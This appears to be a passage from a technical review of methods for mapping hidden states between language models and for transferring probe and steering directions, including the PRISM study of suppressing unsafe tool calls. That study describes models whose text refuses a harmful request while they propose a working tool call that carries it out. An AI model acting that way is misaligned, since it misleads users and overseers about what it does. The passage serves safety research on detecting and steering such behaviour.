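Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, let the data decide which layers belong together. Their method, MATCHA, estimates the target's state at layer l from all the source's layers at once:

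ŷ(l) = F(Σ α(l, j) · x(j))

The weights α(l, j) add up to 1 over the source layers j, and F is a small network that maps the source's coordinates to the target's. A second small network computes the weights from the source's states, so they can vary between prompts.

They trained it on about a thousand conversations for each of 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with up to eight billion parameters. To test it, they found the real target state closest to each estimate. That state came from the same prompt as the estimate in 81 to 85% of cases, compared with 69 to 76% when they fixed the layers by relative depth. The gains were largest between models from different families.

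The learned weights followed relative depth only loosely. Deeper target layers drew on deeper source layers, but each drew on a band of neighbouring source layers. These bands departed from equal relative depth in the middle of the network, especially when the models had different numbers of layers. Keeping only the strongest source layer for each target layer made the estimates much worse, but that comparison is somewhat unfair because Sudakov and colleagues had trained the translation to work with the whole band. The relative-depth version is a better benchmark because they trained it separately.

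Sudakov and colleagues mapped one model's states into another and applied the second model's probe for detecting false answers to trivia questions. Compared with using relative depth, this raised the AUROC modestly, from 0.664 to 0.693 when mapping smaller models into larger ones and from 0.654 to 0.658 when mapping larger models into smaller ones. Carrying a steering vector has a further problem because the source layers that best predict a target layer may not include the one where the vector worked. Researchers still have to test steering in the target model.

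### Carrying a direction for unsafe tool calls

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, applied activation maps to tool calls. They studied requests that a model should refuse, such as one to exclude job candidates from poor neighbourhoods. They counted a response as unsafe if it proposed a working tool call that advanced the request, even if the accompanying text was a refusal.

Their direction comes from how often a model misbehaves on each prompt. They sampled four responses to each of 35 scenarios in five languages and recorded the hidden state h(i) at the last token of the prompt. In each language they computed

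average over i of (z(i) − z̄) · h(i)

where z(i) is the share of unsafe responses to prompt i and z̄ is the average share. They then added up the five results. If the average is 0.25, a prompt with two unsafe responses out of four gets a weight of 0.25, and a prompt with none gets −0.25.

Bonás and colleagues carried the direction from Qwen3.5-9B to the 27B version, from Ministral 3 8B to 14B, and from Llama-3.1-8B to 70B. To map states from one model to the other, they ran only harmless tool-use prompts through both, reduced each model's states to their 256 main components, and fitted a ridge regression between the components. They used a probe to choose the layer in each model instead of matching depths, which paired layer 21 of 34 with layer 20 of 40 in Ministral and layer 26 of 32 with layer 78 of 80 in Llama.

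Subtracting the carried direction reduced the rate of unsafe responses by 7.65 percentage points in Ministral 3 14B and by 35.15 in Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers selected no steering strength for Qwen3.5-27B because it had made no relevant calls in the 340 responses used for tuning. Random directions changed the rates in the larger models by at most 1.63 points. Accuracy on ordinary tasks that require a tool fell by at most 2.84 points across all the interventions, so the models hadn't simply stopped calling tools.

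The measured size of the effect depends heavily on which language model judges the responses, and no human checked the judgments. When Bonás and colleagues had Claude and Grok review 952 candidate calls from Llama-3.1-70B, the two models' verdicts differed on 59% of them. The 35-point reduction is based on the verdicts of the main judge, DeepSeek. There was a reduction under every judge, but it ranged from 12 to 39 points, which is too wide for the exact figure to be of much use.

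It is also unclear how specific the carried direction is. When Bonás and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-70B the opposite way, a control vector built from shuffled labels had a larger effect than the carried one. They also found that carried directions had no consistent advantage over directions computed in the larger models themselves.

They don't report coverage scores. Their harmless prompts contain tool descriptions, which ordinary questions lack, but those prompts may vary little along the direction that separates safe from unsafe calls. Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that including a few unlabeled unsafe requests when fitting the map could improve the transfer.

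The same study tested two easier kinds of transfer within a single model. A direction built from five other languages reduced unsafe responses in Arabic by 22 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Directions built with labels from a quantized copy of the model, with weights compressed to four bits, had nearly the same effects in the original as directions built with the original's own labels.

### When carrying a direction beats rebuilding it

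Fitting a map requires running the target and recording its hidden states. Anyone who can do that can also compute a direction in the target directly, so the fair comparison is between a carried direction and one built from the same prompts. Armstrong and colleagues made it both with and without labels for those prompts. Without labels, they used the main direction in which the target's states vary. The sentiment rows give the difference in accuracy from the target's usual probe, in points:

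| Direction | Prompts | Carried | Built without labels | Built with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 16 per class | 103% | 92% | 97% |
| Correctness, ARC | 10 questions | 44% | −76% | 70% |
| Correctness, ARC | 200 questions | 88% | −14% | 109% |
| Correctness, TruthfulQA | 10 questions | 91% | 81% | 96% |
| Correctness, TruthfulQA | 200 questions | 98% | 86% | 101% |
| Sentiment | 10 reviews | −3.6 | −22.3 | −12.7 |
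| Sentiment | 256 reviews | +0.8 | −22.3 | +1.6 |

Carrying a refusal direction from one model into another has no practical advantage over finding it directly in the second model. The only labels needed to find it are whether each instruction is harmful or harmless, and a researcher has to decide that anyway when choosing the prompts.

For correctness, carrying a direction clearly beats having no labels, but a few labels are enough to match it. The target's own direction reached 86% with 25 labelled ARC questions, about the same as the carried direction with 200 unlabelled ones. Few researchers would find it worthwhile to fit a map just to avoid labelling 25 questions. Carrying makes more sense when labels are hard to get or the behaviour is rare.

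Neither is true of the call decision, because the first token of each answer supplies the label and a few hundred prompts produce plenty of examples of both kinds. Gong and colleagues needed 300 pairs, or 600 runs, to compute a vector, while Armstrong and colleagues' general map needed 5,400 runs of the target model. A map could still be worthwhile for carrying many directions between the same two layers, as long as its prompts cover all of them.

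Unsafe calls are a better candidate, because a model that rarely makes them provides few examples to average. In the runs that Bonás and colleagues used to choose a layer for Qwen3.5-9B, 2 of 2,560 responses were unsafe. A model that makes unsafe calls more often could supply the missing examples. Testing the direction would still be difficult, because a model that almost never makes unsafe calls has very few to prevent.

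Researchers can choose among several source models without labels. Armstrong and colleagues replaced the target model's states on ordinary questions with mapped states from each source and measured how much the target's next-word probabilities changed. Carrying the refusal direction from the source that changed them least raised the average transfer share from 54% to 67%. Choosing the best source in hindsight would have given 80%, and adding 32 well-chosen prompts to the map did better than both ways of choosing a source.

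Whether a model needs a tool depends on the model. A sum that is too hard for a model with four billion parameters may be easy for one with 70 billion, so a need probe carried from the first to the second could reflect the smaller model's limits. Need still looks like another good candidate for transfer, because measuring it directly means letting the model try each question without a tool, often several times.
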